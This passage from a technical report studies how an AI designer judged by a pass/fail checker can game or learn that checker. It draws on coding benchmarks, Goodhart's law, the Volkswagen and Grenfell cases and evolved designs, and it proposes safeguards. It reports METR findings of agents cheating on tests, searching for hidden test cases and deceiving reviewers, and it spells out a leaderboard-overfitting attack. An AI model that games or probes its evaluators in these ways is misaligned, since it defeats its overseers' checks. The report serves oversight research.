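A firm might collect many passing layouts and build the cheapest, instead of building the first one that passes. The designer may never receive a verdict, so this is still final-check use, but the share of sound outcomes in the 10,000-layout example can drop from 32% to 2%. MacDermott's distinction therefore protects the firm only if the firm also doesn't choose among the passing layouts, or chooses by something that correlates with soundness.

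Bayesian optimisation breaks the other requirement, because it submits more layouts like those that passed. MacDermott accepts that developers who search this way can end up fitting the validation test, but he says experience shows this is much less of a problem than fitting the training objective. For the office floor, the damage depends on how the verdicts change *q* and *f*. The table gives four hypothetical outcomes for another 10,000 layouts, with *s* fixed at 95%.

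| Effect of earlier verdicts on the designer | *q* | *f* | Sound passes | Unsound passes | Share of passes that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain resampling) | 1% | 2% | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| Better at evading the checker | 1% | 20% | 95 | 1,980 | 5% |
| Better at both sound design and evasion | 10% | 20% | 950 | 1,800 | 35% |
| Better mainly at sound design | 10% | 4% | 950 | 360 | 73% |

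The firm sees only the pass rate, which rises in all three cases where the designer learns. It rises least, to 13%, when the designer mostly learns sound design, even though that case produces the best designs. It rises to 21% when the designer only gets better at evasion. A firm that judged its designer by the pass rate would therefore prefer the evasive one.

Whether a designer learns evasion or sound design depends partly on which passing layout is closest to the rejected one. MacDermott's 10% figure is based on the assumption that an evasion is always close by, as it is when a checker measures corridors only at the doorways. If the checker measures the whole corridor, the closest passing layout has a wider corridor, so feedback leads the designer to fix the fault.

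The published reply to MacDermott expresses the general point in odds. The odds that a passing candidate is sound equal the odds before the test multiplied by *s*/*f*. In the 10,000-layout example, odds of 1 to 99 multiplied by 47.5 give odds of 0.48, which is the same 32% probability. Training on a test usually lowers *s*/*f*, but it can also raise *q*, and the result depends on which effect is larger. The reply therefore rejects both the rule that developers should never train on a test and the rule that they always should. In the reply's worst case, unsound candidates pass more often than sound ones, so the firm would do better to take the designer's first layout than to wait for one that passes.

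The reply also argues that developers should use failures to identify bad methods and stop using them, and that this works better than plain resampling. For example, an office designer could drop a type of floor plan after it had failed repeatedly. Plain resampling is also slow. At a pass rate of 2.93%, the designer needs 34 submissions on average, or about 16 months of human review, and few firms would pay for that without learning from the failures.

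Research on language models is mixed on whether training a model against a checker teaches it to evade the checker. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* discusses programs that watch a model's written reasoning, or "chain of thought", for signs of misconduct. It argues that training against an imperfect measure of good behaviour can help produce good behaviour. It also lists a study by the research group FAR whose title states that lie detectors can induce either honesty or evasion.

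### Repeated attempts at programming tasks

Programming is a convenient place to study repeated attempts because researchers can pair a weak checker with a much stricter test. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) used two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. The checker was the original unit tests, which run a program on a few inputs and compare its outputs with the right answers. The paper used much larger sets of hidden tests for the same problems to determine whether a program was really correct. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per problem on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

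One HumanEval problem asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a function that did this but also cut decimals down to whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers, but it failed the hidden tests, which included decimals. Other incorrect solutions passed the original tests but failed on an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs.

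Among programs that passed the original tests, the share that were wrong fell almost linearly as a model's overall ability rose, and this held across several families of models. Resampling therefore helps a weak model only up to a point. If 80% of its passing programs are correct, it can't match a stronger model that gets 85% right at the first attempt, because writing more programs doesn't raise the 80%. Several models in the study could not have matched GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

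The researchers then penalised false passes. A correct program earned 1 point, a false pass lost between 0 and 8 points, and a model that found no passing program within *K* attempts earned nothing. With a penalty of 4 points, the best value of *K* was five or less for all four models they examined, even though computing was treated as free. With high enough penalties, the best *K* was zero, so the model was not worth using. The version of *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 puts the best number of attempts at "often fewer than 10".

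Although each program comes from the same model under the same conditions, extra attempts do harm because problems differ in difficulty. Stroebl and colleagues built a simple model of this with figures they had observed for Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. In it, 58% of problems are easy, and Llama solves these 87% of the time. The other 42% are hard, and it solves them 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones.

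With these figures, a program that passes on the first attempt is correct 84% of the time. If the first attempt fails, the problem is probably hard, and a program that passes on the second attempt is correct only 58% of the time. The figure drops to 42% on the third attempt and keeps falling towards 37%. If a false pass does as much harm as a correct program does good, the third attempt does more harm than good on average.

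The same would apply to a firm with many office floors to design. A pass on the first submission suggests an easy site, but if it takes forty submissions, the designer may have few sound layouts to offer for that site. MacDermott's 50% is correct when the firm knows *q*. If it doesn't, every "fail" is some evidence that *q* is low for this site, so the layout that eventually passes is less likely to be sound.

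The size of the effect varied between models, and the researchers could not identify why. False passes rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but much more gradually for the Code Llama and Command models, which performed best with a higher number of attempts. The study covered only short programs with human-written tests.

A checker also rejects some sound work, which matters when deciding how many attempts to allow. Iyengar studied an AI agent that tried to fix faults in real software, with a language model as the checker. When the agent had only one attempt, using the checker lowered the share of faults fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected some good fixes and the agent couldn't replace them. A stricter checker became worthwhile when the agent had more attempts. The comparison counted a wrong fix and no fix as equally bad, which a building firm would not do.

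### A designer that does not know what the rules are for

Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models produce more fragile programs because they understand the tasks less well. A restricted designer also lacks some understanding, since it has been taught how smoke moves but not why a school corridor may need to be 72 inches wide. If the finding carries over, a larger share of its passes on such rules will be unsound than for a designer that has been taught their purpose.

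However, Iyengar reanalysed the same programs and found that stronger models' wrong programs passed the original HumanEval tests more often. The share that passed rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the rank correlation between ability and this share was 0.97, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly. A strong model's mistakes are presumably subtler, so a few simple tests are less likely to expose them.

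The two findings are compatible because Iyengar measured *f*, while Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that were wrong, which also depends on *q*. Suppose, for illustration, that the weak model gets 10% of its programs right and the strong one 85%, and that every correct program passes. With Iyengar's values of *f*, 88% of the weak model's passing programs would be correct, compared with 95% of the strong model's. The strong model has the higher share because it writes far fewer wrong programs, even though its wrong programs are harder to catch.

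A restricted designer could have the disadvantages of both models. It may be such an excellent engineer that its unsound layouts look competent and often pass. It may also produce few sound layouts on rules whose purpose it doesn't know. If *q* were 10%, as for the weak model, and *f* were 31%, as for the strong one, only 26% of the layouts that passed would be sound.

These inferences from coding models are weak. Vicuna-7B was poor at programming in general, whereas a restricted designer would lack only one subject and might be strong in the rest. Such a designer could often reach a sound layout from physics alone, since what makes an escape route good doesn't depend on the regulations. The models are also old, and none of them was trained on a checker's verdicts. A better test, which nobody seems to have run, would compare two designers of equal technical ability, one trained with the regulations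 and one without, and count the unsound layouts that each got past the checker.

Iyengar's results also bear on how often the firm must test its checker. He compared two Llama models on MATH-500 using 19 graders that give scores instead of verdicts. At a fixed pass mark, 16 of the 19 graders passed more of the stronger model's wrong answers than the weaker model's. When he reset the pass mark for each model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the difference disappeared, and only nine graders were still more lenient towards the stronger model. A pass/fail checker has no pass mark to reset, so the firm would have to measure *f* again each time it changed its designer.

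### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which a measure diverges from the goal it stands for. In the paper's basic set-up, which closely resembles a pass/fail checker, a regulator can't observe the goal directly, so it sets a threshold on the measure and permits everything that scores above it.

*Regressional* failure occurs because an imperfect measure reflects error as well as the goal. Selecting candidates with high scores therefore also selects for errors in their favour. The 198 false passes among the 10,000 layouts partly result from this. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, and calls this the easiest kind of failure to handle because a statistician can correct for it. The soundness formula is such a correction. The firm can use it to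 predict that 32% of the passing layouts will be sound, but not to identify those 95 layouts.

Repeating the measurement removes the error only if the mistakes are independent. On MATH-500, Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of one raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones, a proportionally larger increase. On GPQA, where the judges shared fewer mistakes, the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than a single judgement did, and with 64 candidate answers per question the share of correct final answers rose by 4.8 percentage points.

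In *extremal* failure, selection leads to unusual cases in which the usual relationship between measure and goal breaks down. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds faster than it was built for. The minimums in a building code may work in ordinary offices partly because architects exceed some of them. A designer that minimises cost will tend to set every dimension to its minimum at once, and the people who wrote the code may never have seen such a building.

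*Causal* failure arises when someone changes the measure without changing what used to connect it to the goal. Suppose that wide doorways in past plans were usually the work of careful architects, who also planned well for smoke and stairs. A stand-in model trained on those plans will predict a pass for layouts with wide doorways. If the designer then widens only the doorways, the model will predict a pass even though the stairs and smoke protection are no better. Designers of physical products have done similar things, such as tuning engines to an emissions test.

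None of these three failures requires the designer to know that a checker exists. The firm can cause regressional and extremal failures on its own by applying a threshold to layouts from an ignorant designer. Causal failure happens only if somebody acts on a pattern in past results, but they can do so by honest mistake.

*Adversarial* failure involves another party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two forms, and ignorance of the checker helps only against the deliberate one, in which the other party knows which measure the regulator will use and exploits it. A designer that knows nothing about its checker can't do this at the start, although a good stand-in model would gradually make it possible.

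The other form is the *cobra effect*, named after a story about colonial India in which the British authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred the snakes to collect the money. In this form, the regulator creates the incentive. A firm does the same when it rewards its designer for designs that pass the checker, and the designer can respond without understanding the checker because it only has to repeat whatever earned a reward.

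The harm from optimising against a checker depends on how serious its false passes can be. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimising a measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how common very large gaps between the measure and the goal are. A long search wastes effort but does little damage if the checker's worst mistake is to pass a corridor that is an inch too narrow. But if the checker occasionally passes a floor with only one usable exit, a long search for the cheapest layout is likely to find such a floor. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds a benign case.

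### Models that study their graders

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied Goodhart's law in language models by measuring what happens when a program optimises against a learned stand-in for a better judge. It did not cover deliberate gaming, because the models involved were not powerful enough for adversarial strategies, and it warned that its results might break down once models became capable of them.

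METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, found in its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) that at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. Some agents searched for hidden test cases or wrote exploits that modified themselves. METR attributes this behaviour to training that rewards results instead of honest effort, which is another example of the cobra effect. It also found deception in about 25 of the 44 incidents of misaligned behaviour it analysed. In five of these, the agent's actions could have fooled a user even on closer review. After a later incident, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents appeared to be mainly trying to learn how their scorer worked.

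These agents knew a lot about software and people, and many could run code and inspect their surroundings. A restricted designer that can only submit layouts has no hidden files to search, but it does receive verdicts. A capable system could infer from these verdicts that something is judging its work, then choose submissions to find out how. If the checker were a rule engine, the system could do this without knowing anything about people.

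One case in METR's report did depend on knowledge of people. An AI agent that had cheated on a task reasoned about how a human would review the result, then widened a confidence interval, the stated margin of error, so that the answer would "look plausible". A designer without a model of people would find that much harder. It might still find the wider interval by trial and error if the reviewer's verdicts rewarded it often enough.

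## Designs that passed the test and failed its purpose

Physical engineering has well-documented cases of products that passed a test without serving its purpose. In some cases people studied the test and set out to beat it, while in others an automated search found a weakness in the test without anyone intending to deceive. The difference matters for a restricted designer because withholding knowledge of a test can prevent only the failures that depend on that knowledge.

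### Diesel cars that recognised the laboratory

US regulators limit how much nitrogen oxide (NOx), a harmful gas in diesel exhaust, a new car may emit. The standard test uses a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays still. The car follows a schedule of speeds called a *drive cycle*. The schedule is fixed so that laboratories can compare cars, but this also means that software can recognise it.

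According to a criminal complaint summarised in the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, Volkswagen employees in Germany began designing a diesel engine for the American market in 2006. They realised that it would not meet the stricter emissions limits due in 2007, so they started work on software that could tell a test from ordinary driving. *Information*, the US criminal charge against a Volkswagen engineer named Liang, describes how he and others refined the software around 2008. The software recognised the drive cycles that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used and switched the car into a mode that met the NOx limit.

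Volkswagen sold cars that ran their full emissions controls only during the test, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. On the road, they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of NOx. The US Department of Justice reports in *United States v. Volkswagen* that about 590,000 of the cars were sold in the country.

If the engineers were right that their engine could not meet the limit, then none of their candidate designs met it, and any pass was a false pass, however good the laboratory's instruments were.

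The laboratory test did not expose the software. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, the first evidence came in 2014, when researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, measured high NOx emissions from Volkswagen diesels in use. When the EPA and California's regulator demanded an explanation, the company admitted that the cars had a second calibration meant to run only during certification tests.

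Regulators then changed their tests. Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reports that the EPA told manufacturers it would add tests designed to find such software. The European Union had been preparing an on-road test before the scandal and made it compulsory for new car models in September 2017. A portable analyser measures the exhaust while someone drives the car in traffic. Traffic and weather differ on every drive, so software has no fixed test schedule to detect.

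### Fire tests and what the certificates covered

In June 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. A recent refurbishment had covered the building with Reynobond panels, which have a plastic core between two sheets of aluminium. The insulation behind the panels included Celotex RS5000, a combustible foam. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report*, published in 2024, examined how manufacturers had tested and sold these products and Kingspan K15, another insulation foam.

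The main British fire test for such walls, BS 8414, applies to a complete cladding system. A laboratory builds a section of wall several metres high, lights a fire at the bottom and records temperatures further up. A pass shows how that combination of panels, insulation and fixings behaved, and a different combination may burn differently.

Celotex failed its first test and passed the second, in May 2014. Housing Today's *Arconic, Celotex and Kingspan slammed for ‘systematic dishonesty’ by inquiry report* reports the Inquiry's finding that the second wall contained two sets of fire-resistant magnesium oxide boards, placed in critical positions to ensure it passed. The test report did not mention them. Inside Housing, citing an expert's evidence to the Inquiry, reports that the boards were 6 mm thick and stood between the temperature recorders. According to the British radio station LBC, Celotex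 then sold RS5000 as acceptable for buildings over 18 metres tall.

The company may have received advice as well as a "fail" result. Inside Housing reports that a Celotex witness said the author of the test report had advised him, after the first attempt, that thicker cladding panels might help. The author told the Inquiry that he could not recall such a conversation. Celotex says that its own review after the fire found the differences between the wall it tested and the wall it described, and that its current management had not known about them.

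In 2005, a system containing Kingspan's K15 passed a large-scale test. Inside Housing recounts that Kingspan knew the result applied only to the whole system, but marketed K15 as suitable for high-rise buildings in all circumstances. The company also obtained certificates supporting this claim from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), which certifies building products, and from Local Authority Building Control, a body that purported to represent building inspectors.

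Arconic sold its Reynobond panels in two forms. Builders could rivet flat panels to the wall or hang panels folded into shallow trays called cassettes, which were used on Grenfell Tower. In December 2014, a French laboratory rated the riveted form Class C for reaction to fire and the cassette form Class E, close to the bottom of the European scale. Housing Today reports that Arconic did not tell the BBA about these results.

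The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that, by the time of the refurbishment, certificates from these two bodies had become a "powerful marketing tool". With a certificate, a buyer didn't have to read the test report, which might have shown that the test covered a different wall. A bare "pass" for an office layout would also leave out the conditions of the approval. If the checker approved a floor for 40 people and the firm later put 80 there, the firm could still point to a genuine pass.

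### Columns trimmed to two limits at once

A slender part under compression can *buckle*, or suddenly bend sideways. A column made of thin plates can buckle in two ways. In *overall buckling*, the whole column bows. In *local buckling*, the column stays straight but its plates ripple. For the same amount of metal, a box-shaped column with wider, thinner walls resists bowing better but ripples under a smaller load. The lightest column for a given load therefore seems to be one that would bow and ripple at the same load, because any spare strength against either looks like wasted metal.

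*Buckling of Shells* (Bushnell, 1981) describes this as the conventional rule for designing light structures. An optimiser will reach the same result without being told the rule. If its task is to minimise weight and pass one check for each of the two kinds of buckling, it keeps removing metal until neither check has any margin left.

In 1962, the engineers Koiter and Skaloud warned that such a design might be unusually sensitive to *imperfections*, the small departures from ideal shape that every real structure has. Van der Neut later confirmed this for a simple column made of two flat plates (flanges) held apart by thin webs. *Mode Interaction in Structures* traces the later theory, including Koiter's 1976 general treatment and a book by Michael Thompson and Giles Hunt on structures whose ways of buckling coincide.

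The loss of strength is easy to estimate for van der Neut's column. Suppose it has to carry 100 tonnes, and its calculated loads for overall and local buckling are both exactly 100 tonnes.

1. A flange that has rippled can still carry load, but it has only 0.4083 of its original stiffness against further compression.
2. When the column starts to bow, the flange on the inside of the curve takes extra compression and ripples. The other flange stays flat.
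3. The column's resistance to bowing is proportional to *k*<sub>1</sub>*k*<sub>2</sub>/(*k*<sub>1</sub> + *k*<sub>2</sub>), where *k*<sub>1</sub> and *k*<sub>2</sub> are the stiffnesses of the flanges. With two flat flanges of stiffness 1, this comes to 0.5. With one rippled flange, it comes to 0.4083/1.4083, or 0.29.
4. The column therefore keeps 0.29/0.5, or 58%, of its resistance to bowing. The load at which it bows is proportional to that resistance, so it falls from 100 tonnes to about 58.

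If both flanges ripple, the figure is 41 tonnes. A column with perfectly flat flanges would show no weakness before 100 tonnes. Real flanges are slightly wavy from the start, and the waves grow as the load increases, so the column loses stiffness before that load. According to Bushnell, such a column fails at between 41% and 100% of the ideal load for overall buckling, depending on how wavy the flanges are. Van der Neut's calculation implies that, with one flange rippled, the column would have to be about 24% shorter to stay stable at 100 tonnes.

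A checker that assumes ideal geometry would pass this column, because it calculates the two buckling loads separately and both are high enough. Its arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the plates are flat. That assumption causes little error in a column with plenty of margin against one kind of buckling, but a large error in this one.

Experiments support the theory. In tests Bushnell describes, researchers gave stiffened epoxy plastic panels a slight ripple by heating them, loading them and letting them cool. Imperfections reduced the panels' strength most in designs whose two buckling loads coincided.

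It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Crawford and Hedgepeth concluded that the conventional rule carried no great penalty for lattice columns or sandwich panels, provided the engineer left a margin for unknown imperfections. Thompson and Lewis found that a small change improved the two-flange column. If the flanges are only slightly wavy, the best column of a given weight would bow at a somewhat lower load than the one at which its flanges ripple.

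Engineers often provide the margin through a *knockdown factor*, a number below 1 by which they multiply the calculated buckling load. For cylinders, they derive the factor from tests of real cylinders. A checker that applied such a factor would reject the 100-tonne column, but the factor reflects only the structures engineers have tested. If those structures had larger margins than an optimiser's designs, the factor may be too lenient for the designs.

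None of this requires knowledge of institutions. A restricted designer would know the mechanics of buckling, so it could allow for wavy plates in its own calculations. It might still submit the fragile column if the firm asked only for the lightest structure that passes. The firm can reduce that risk by asking for a column that carries its load despite realistic imperfections.

### Evolved designs that exploit their evaluator

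The column's optimiser uses a sensible model of buckling with one bad assumption, but other searches start with no model of the problem. In *digital evolution*, a program creates many random designs, scores them, and makes altered copies of the best for the next round. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories of such searches producing results their creators had not expected.

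One search designed the software for a system that stops aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the pressure on the drums. The researcher, Feldt, expected slow progress, so he became suspicious when nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once, and he traced them to the simulator. The winning software applied a force so large that the number exceeded what the computer's memory could hold and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot.

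In another case, an evolved set of lenses scored twice as well as the best designs from an earlier study. It met every written requirement, but one lens was more than 20 metres thick. The aircraft simulator had calculated a force wrongly, and the lens specification had left out a limit that any optical engineer would have taken for granted. Gaps in a building checker also arise from wrong calculations and missing requirements.

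Fixing one gap in a test may only expose another. A team looking for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms used a physical model that experts had examined carefully. The search put all the atoms at the same point. When the physicists corrected the model and ran the search again, the result broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

The case closest to Volkswagen's is a biological experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for computing time. Ofria, who ran it, wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system measured each new mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. The organisms had no information about this pass/fail test.

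Copying speeds stayed constant at first, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Mutants that stopped copying when they received those inputs passed the test, then copied quickly everywhere else. He changed the inputs to match the normal environment, but copying speeds kept rising. Some organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their copying only part of the time, and one that did so half the time had an even chance of passing the test. Ofria solved the problem by monitoring copying speeds in the normal environment and removing any organism that copied faster than its ancestors, much as the researchers in West Virginia measured cars in use.

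These stories show that such failures happen, but not how often. Lehman and colleagues chose the most striking of 90 submissions and would not have included a search that worked as intended.

Tests on real hardware can have gaps too. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997), Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a chip that software can rewire. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one, using 100 of the chip's cells and no clock. His program tested 50 circuits on the chip in each of 5,000 rounds, which took two to three weeks. The final circuit worked perfectly as far as he could tell by eye.

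Only 32 of the 100 cells affected the circuit's performance, and some of these had no connected path to the output. When Thompson held one of them at a constant value, the circuit still performed much worse. He suggested that the cells might influence their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects, which chip designers normally try to exclude.

The circuit therefore depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked over the 10 °C range it had been exposed to, but its output became unsteady when he opened the windows on a cool evening or put a 60-watt bulb next to the chip. Moving it to another part of the same chip reduced its score by about 7%. Another circuit from the final round worked almost perfectly there, and 100 more rounds restored full performance, so the dependence was not hard to correct. The circuit succeeded as a one-off, but a mass-produced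 version would have passed its test and then failed in some customers' devices.

### What the designer needed to know

The last column of the table assumes a pass/fail checker with the same gap.

| Case | Who knew the test | Gap | How it came to light | Could a restricted designer have produced it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen's diesel software | The engineers | The test covered only a recognisable drive cycle | Measurements of cars in use | Yes, with enough verdicts |
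| Celotex's fire test | The company | The report left out the added boards | A review after the fire | Not the false report, but possibly boards placed to suit the thermometers |
| Kingspan's marketing | The company | Buyers took a pass for one wall to cover others | The Inquiry | No, since people sell the product |
| Arconic's panels | The company | The certifier never received a bad result | The Inquiry | No, since people report the results |
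| Two-flange column | Nobody needed to | The check assumed flat plates | Theory, then experiments | Yes, easily |
| Aircraft brakes | Nobody needed to | The simulator miscalculated large forces | Scores that were too good | Yes, if the checker used the same simulator |
| Digital organisms | Nobody needed to | The test inputs never changed | Rising copying speeds | Yes, for products that respond to inputs |
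| Evolved circuit | Nobody needed to | The test used one part of one chip | Heating, cooling and moving it | Unlikely from verdicts alone |

Keeping a designer ignorant of institutions helps most with the fire tests, because leaving a result out of a report requires knowing who will read it and what they would do with the missing information. But staff at the firm that employs the designer do know these things, and they can still test one wall and sell a different one.

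If the checker judges a wall by the temperatures at a few fixed points, a restricted designer can learn from its verdicts that fire-resistant material near those points leads to a pass. The designer would then propose a wall with protection in those places and little elsewhere. Even if the firm built exactly that wall and described it honestly, the wall would be unsafe.

Volkswagen's cheating was deliberate, but Ofria's organisms suggest that a search could arrive at a similar trick by accident. Suppose a firm asks a restricted designer for an office ventilation controller that uses as little energy as possible. The checker always tests air flow in the evening, when the building is empty. A controller that runs the fans at full speed only when nobody is there would pass, and it would save energy during the day, when people need the air. The designer would not have to be told that inspections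 exist. It would need only enough verdicts to find out which settings pass, and a controller with a sensor that distinguishes an empty building from a full one. A floor layout can't behave differently during an inspection, so this danger is limited to designs that respond to their surroundings.

Yes-or-no answers make some gaps much harder to find. In Thompson's experiment, no circuit in the first round showed any ability to do the task, and about 3,500 rounds passed before one looked perfect on the oscilloscope. A checker that accepted only perfect circuits would have returned "fail" about 175,000 times by then, without indicating which circuits were improving. The search needed a score that rewarded very small improvements. Thompson's earlier attempts, which scored only whether the output was above or below the chip's logic threshold, had failed.

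Feldt's search, by contrast, found the fault in the simulator almost immediately, and a designer that received only verdicts could probably have found it by chance too. Limited feedback therefore gives less protection when more of the possible designs exploit a fault. It also protects only the checker's simulator. A restricted designer will normally have its own simulators, which can score every attempt in detail, and it can exploit their faults without submitting anything. A checker with different software might then catch the bad design, but one with the same simulator would pass it.

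When a design exploits a gap in the test by accident, the fault may also take longer to discover. Some Volkswagen employees knew what the second calibration was for, and the company could admit it when regulators asked. If a search had produced the ventilation controller, perhaps nobody at the firm would know that it cut the air supply during the day. Investigators would have no plan to find, so the fault would probably remain until someone measured the air in an occupied office.

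## Safeguards against leakage and gaming

A firm that relies on a pass/fail checker has to limit both *leakage* and *gaming*, and few safeguards are very effective against both. Leakage occurs when the designer learns the regulations from the verdicts. Gaming occurs when the designer produces designs that pass but are not sound. This can happen by accident, since a search can exploit a gap that nobody knew about.

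### Query budgets

A *query budget* is a fixed limit on the number of verdicts a designer may receive. Each verdict carries at most one bit, so *k* verdicts reveal at most *k* bits. Finding a corridor limit to the nearest inch takes six verdicts and finding it to the nearest millimetre takes 11, so a budget of ten allows the first but not the second.

Ending the project at the first pass lowers the cap on what the verdicts can disclose. With a budget of 100 submissions, the first pass can come on any of the 100 or not at all, so the designer can see only 101 different sequences of verdicts. These disclose at most log<sub>2</sub> 101, or about 6.7 bits, instead of 100. The rule also prevents a binary search for the limits, because that search has to start from a layout that passes.

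The drawback is that some projects end without a design. The table uses the earlier example, in which 2.93% of layouts pass and about a third of those are sound.

| Budget | Chance of a sound layout | Chance of an unsound one | Chance of none | Most bits disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 17% | 74% | 3.5 |
| 30 | 19% | 40% | 41% | 5.0 |
| 100 | 31% | 64% | 5% | 6.7 |

Cutting the budget from 100 to 10 reduces leakage by about three bits but leaves three in four projects without a layout that passes. In every row, two in three passing layouts are unsound, so the cut doesn't make a passing layout more likely to be sound. A smaller budget reduces gaming only if the designer learns from its verdicts how to evade the rules, or if some sites are so hard that late passes are mostly false. The firm can make better use of a small budget by giving the designer plain dimensions in advance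 and keeping the verdicts for rules that need judgement.

Some designers may need very little feedback. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had AI agents do machine-learning research. After training each model, an agent learned only whether it had beaten its previous best on hidden data. A run allowed 50 submissions and ended after seven improvements. Those seven improvements can be placed in about 14 million ways, so the answers disclosed about 24 bits instead of 50. On all eight datasets, these agents matched or slightly beat agents that saw the full numerical score. However, the agents given less feedback started from working code and were told of improvements along the way, whereas the office designer may submit dozens of layouts without passing.

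A budget for each project also gives little protection if the designer remembers earlier projects. Finding all 44 limits to the millimetre takes about 460 bits. At 3.5 bits per project, a designer could in principle learn all the limits in about 130 projects, and a large firm might finish that many in a year or two.

### Erasing the designer's memory

After each project, the firm can erase what the designer has learned. If the designer is a language model whose weights stay fixed, the firm can start a new session with an empty prompt. If the designer was trained on the verdicts it received, the firm should restore a copy saved before the project. Training the knowledge out is less safe, because Marosi and Antal found that a model's low score on a withheld skill barely predicts how fast the model will relearn that skill.

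The firm also has to remove everything outside the designer that preserves the verdicts:

- the submitted layouts and the record of which ones passed;
- the stand-in model, and any model of merit that treated failures as bad scores;
- notes that the designer wrote for later use;
- default dimensions that engineers changed after a run of failures;
- passing layouts in the library of examples that the next designer will study.

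The last two are easy to miss because they look like ordinary engineering work. The firm will want to keep its finished plans, but it can store them where the designer can't read them.

Retaining even a very small amount of information can undo the erasure. In another experiment, Bertran and colleagues had a language model summarise an agent's discoveries in at most 32 tokens, roughly two dozen words. They gave the summary to a fresh agent, which had the training data but none of the earlier agent's code, records or hidden data. The fresh agent came within 5% of the original's performance, or beat it, at 38 of 41 stages. Without a summary, it only matched the original's first attempt. In the office, a note of that length could hold the corridor width, the number of staircases and several other limits.

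Erasure is inefficient because every project starts from ignorance. A designer that needed 103 submissions for its first floor will need about as many for its fiftieth, and the firm loses any sound engineering that the designer learned from its failures. But erasure also stops the designer from building up a collection of gaps from one project to the next. The designer can still stumble on gaps within a project, as in the earlier example, where a designer with no memory at all produced 198 false passes.

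### How repeated submissions overfit a fixed test

Some checkers judge a design by a sample of cases. A checker might simulate fires that start at a fixed set of points and pass any layout that gets people out in enough of them. A designer can then *overfit* the test by producing layouts that do well on those fires and worse on others. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) notes that a few submissions can in principle be enough to overfit, because each one can build on earlier results.

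The clearest example comes from machine-learning competitions such as those on the website Kaggle. Entrants submit predictions for a set of questions whose answers the organisers keep secret, and a public leaderboard shows each entrant's score on part of the set. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, described how an entrant could climb this leaderboard while knowing nothing about the subject. With 1,000 yes-or-no questions on the leaderboard, a version of the attack goes like this:

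1. The entrant answers every question by tossing a coin. About 500 answers will be right, give or take 16.
2. The leaderboard shows the score. If it is below 50%, the entrant reverses every answer, so that a sheet with 490 right answers becomes one with 510.
3. The entrant repeats this for 1,000 sheets. On average, each sheet now has about 51.3% of the answers right.
4. For each question, the entrant takes the majority answer across all the sheets. Each sheet is barely better than chance, but their small advantages add up, and the combined sheet gets nearly 80% right.

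The combined sheet would score 50% on new questions, because the coin tosses contain no information about them. Zheng (*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, 2015) ran this version and reached a leaderboard score of about 80% within 1,000 submissions. Blum and Hardt show that the false gain grows roughly as √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* is the number of questions on the leaderboard.

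The attack uses only whether each score was above or below 50%, so restricting the answers to yes or no gives no protection by itself. A designer could attack a checker with 1,000 fixed fires in a similar way, by combining many small changes that each happened to help in a few of the fires.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, is a leaderboard that shows an entrant's new score only if it beats their best so far by more than a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. It rounds each new score it shows to a multiple of that margin. With a margin of one percentage point and a best score of 70%, a submission that gets 70.6% changes nothing, while one that gets 71.4% raises the displayed score to 71%.

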